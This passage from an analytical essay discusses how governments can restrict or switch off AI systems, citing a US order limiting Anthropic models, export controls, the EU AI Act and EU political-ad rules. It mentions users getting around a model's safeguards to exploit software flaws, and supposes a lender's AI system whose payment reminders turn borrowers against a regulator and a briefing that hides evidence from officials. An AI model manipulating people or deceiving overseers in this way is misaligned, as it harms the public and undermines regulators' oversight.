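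The department had acted because people might be able to get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic complied, although it said the flaws it had been shown were minor and that other public models could find them. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

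This is strong evidence that a government can switch off a commercial AI system, since neither the company's objections nor the large number of users delayed the order. But Anthropic had released the models only days earlier and its older ones remained available, so few customers can have lost skills or reorganised their work around the new ones. The Pentagon, by contrast, allowed six months to remove a Claude system that its staff had built into their work. The two orders had different purposes and legal grounds, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference in timing was due to dependence, but they fit the pattern in the exit-cost example.

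Reversing such control would also depend on the government's legal powers. The Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners and would be poorly suited to stopping an American lender from influencing an American regulator. The executive order on AI that Trump signed in June states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models before release, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's arrangement with developers is voluntary only in name. Such informal power can work quickly, but it depends on officials wanting to use it, and they are among the people a political campaign would target.

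Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and to fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them against a model that many businesses need.

The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can apply because of a system's effects, even if nobody intended the system to distort behaviour. A briefing that deliberately hid evidence from officials might qualify if prosecutors could show that it led to significant harm. A polite sentence in a payment reminder that blames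 a fee on government rules probably wouldn't qualify.

A separate EU law, which took effect in October 2025, limits the use of personal data to target political advertisements online. Advertisers need each person's explicit consent, and they may not build profiles from sensitive information such as political opinions. Google and Meta, two of the world's largest advertising companies, responded by ending sales of political advertisements in the EU, saying that the rules were too difficult to comply with.

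Their withdrawal may have reduced political influence less than it seems. Parties can still publish ordinary posts, and the companies' algorithms still decide who sees them. Personal data also added little to persuasion in the largest experiments. Consumer groups lost a way to reach voters too, which could help a lender that already has reason to write to five million borrowers every month.

The law's definition of political advertising includes paid or in-house messages meant to affect a regulatory process, so it could cover a deliberate campaign against the cap. But a message that doesn't come from a political actor, such as a party, counts as political advertising only if it is "designed" to have that effect. If the lender's system had merely kept the reminders that brought in the most money, investigators might find that the messages had turned borrowers against the regulator, but not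 that anyone had designed them to.
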